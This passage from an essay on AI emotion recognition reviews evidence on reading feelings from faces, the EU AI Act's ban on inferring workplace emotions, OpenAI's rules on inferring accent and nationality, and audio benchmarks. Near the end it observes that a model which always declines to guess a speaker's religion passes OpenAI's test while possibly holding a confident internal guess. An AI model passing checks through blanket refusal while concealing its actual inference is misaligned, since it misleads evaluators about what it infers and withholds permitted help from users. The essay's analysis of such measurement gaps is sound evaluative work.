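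Researchers also cannot check a face directly against a feeling. They decide that somebody is angry from the person's own report, other people's judgements or the situation, all of which involve human inference. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer to talk about agreement instead of accuracy. A company that advertises 90% accuracy at detecting anger may only have measured how often its product agrees with people who looked at the same faces. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such technology "detects facial movements, not emotional expressions".

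#### Replies and later evidence

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, reached a similar conclusion. Full versions of the predicted faces co-occurred with the six emotions at an average rate of 0.13. Counting partial versions raised the rate to 0.23. The average correlation between the intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the face was 0.30.

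A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. It pointed out that the association was up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of pooled effects in social and personality research. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a theory about people in general, but one measure then accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other, which is little help in judging one employee in one meeting.

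Studies that look beyond six emotions have found more regularity. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. In *More than just smiling* (2026), Manokara, Teulings and colleagues asked 163 Dutch speakers to recall times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Smiling was a distinctive feature of eight, including elation. Nine others had different signs, such as a turn of the head for interest, and five had no specific facial action.

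These faces were probably easier to tell apart than those in an ordinary conversation. Participants picked the few seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most intensely. They were also alone in the room, so they had less reason to smile out of politeness. The study compared positive emotions only with each other, so it doesn't show how well a smile distinguishes a happy person from an uncomfortable one.

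The evidence on culture is mixed, partly because researchers ask different questions. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) warn against confusing how people produce expressions with how accurately others read feelings from them, or with how viewers respond to a face regardless of what the person feels. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* found that spontaneous expressions of happiness, sadness and fear were largely consistent across cultures, although East Asian groups tended to tone them down. This finding is more encouraging than Barrett and colleagues' assessment.

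Two studies examined whether people in different cultures read faces the same way, though neither result shows whether those readings were right. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found close similarity across cultures for 21 of 28 dimensions of expression, but *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal perception in a community in Tanzania.

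Barrett and colleagues object mainly to reading emotions from faces without context. A current multimodal model can also use the words, the setting and what happened just before, so it could well do better than the software they criticised. That would weaken the scientific reason for the ban but not the concern about power. An employee may not want an employer to know how they feel, and a more accurate system would make those feelings harder to hide.

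### Frowns, accents and an office present

Suppose software on a company's video calls writes "frowning for 14 minutes" beside an employee's name, and a manager concludes that the employee is unhappy. The software reports only a visible expression, which recital 18 allows. But the company uses that report to infer an emotion, and the recital's "unless" seems to cover this use whether the software or a person makes the inference. The vendor could reply that Article 5 bans only AI systems that infer emotions, and here the manager does the inferring. A court might agree with the vendor despite the recital, because recitals help to interpret the articles and don't add rules of their own.

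Leaving the conclusion to the manager doesn't make it more accurate. A manager can mistake concentration for resentment, just as a program can. The software also influences the manager a little by reporting frowns but not nods or blinks, presumably because its makers thought frowns meant something.

The line OpenAI draws has a similar weakness. It groups nationality with accent, but nationality is a legal status that can't be determined from a voice. Somebody who grew up in Leeds may have only an Irish passport, and somebody who learned English from British teachers may never have been to Britain. Concluding that someone is British because they sound British relies on an assumption about who talks that way. By OpenAI's own definition, nationality arguably belongs with the ungrounded inferences. The AI Act's rules on emotion don't apply to judgments about accent or nationality, though a separate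 prohibition covers systems that use biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics.

Suppose the host and guest in the gift clip are colleagues, the host receives the present at the office, and a model watching the video reports that the host is disappointed. The ban seems to apply if the model relied on the host's face, and it doesn't apply if the model relied only on a transcript. If the model relied on the unopened box, the answer is unclear, because the box isn't a characteristic of the host, but the way the host puts it down might be. The report is the same in all three cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether the ban applies.

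### Permission and measurement

Rules about what a system may infer usually have little to do with measurements of what its inferences are based on. OpenAI's test checks whether the model declines to guess a speaker's religion. A model that always declines passes, even if its internal state contains a confident guess. GPT-5.1's tendency not to draw conclusions from appearance counted against it on SIV-Bench but would be an advantage on this test.

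A model can also base a permitted answer on the wrong evidence. It might report a British accent because the speaker mentioned the Tube and a pint, without using the sound of their voice. The answer would be properly hedged and perhaps correct, and OpenAI's test would accept it.

*HearSay Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a model bases its answer on. It tests whether models can infer a speaker's attributes from a recording, and includes a control in which the model receives only a transcript. Comparing the two scores shows how much of the model's accuracy the words alone can produce. The benchmark also records refusals separately from correct answers, so a refusal need not be mistaken for an inability to infer the attribute.

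Another of its experiments instructs the model to ignore the words and to describe qualities such as pitch and resonance before answering. This is a weaker control, because the model still receives the words and may use them anyway. *The Model Hears You* avoids that problem by having every voice speak the same sentence, but this method can't show what the model bases its answers on if it refuses to answer.

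An inference can be unacceptable even when the evidence for it is good. OpenAI asks for caution about accents even though a voice can plausibly reveal them, partly because accurate answers would be useful for surveillance.
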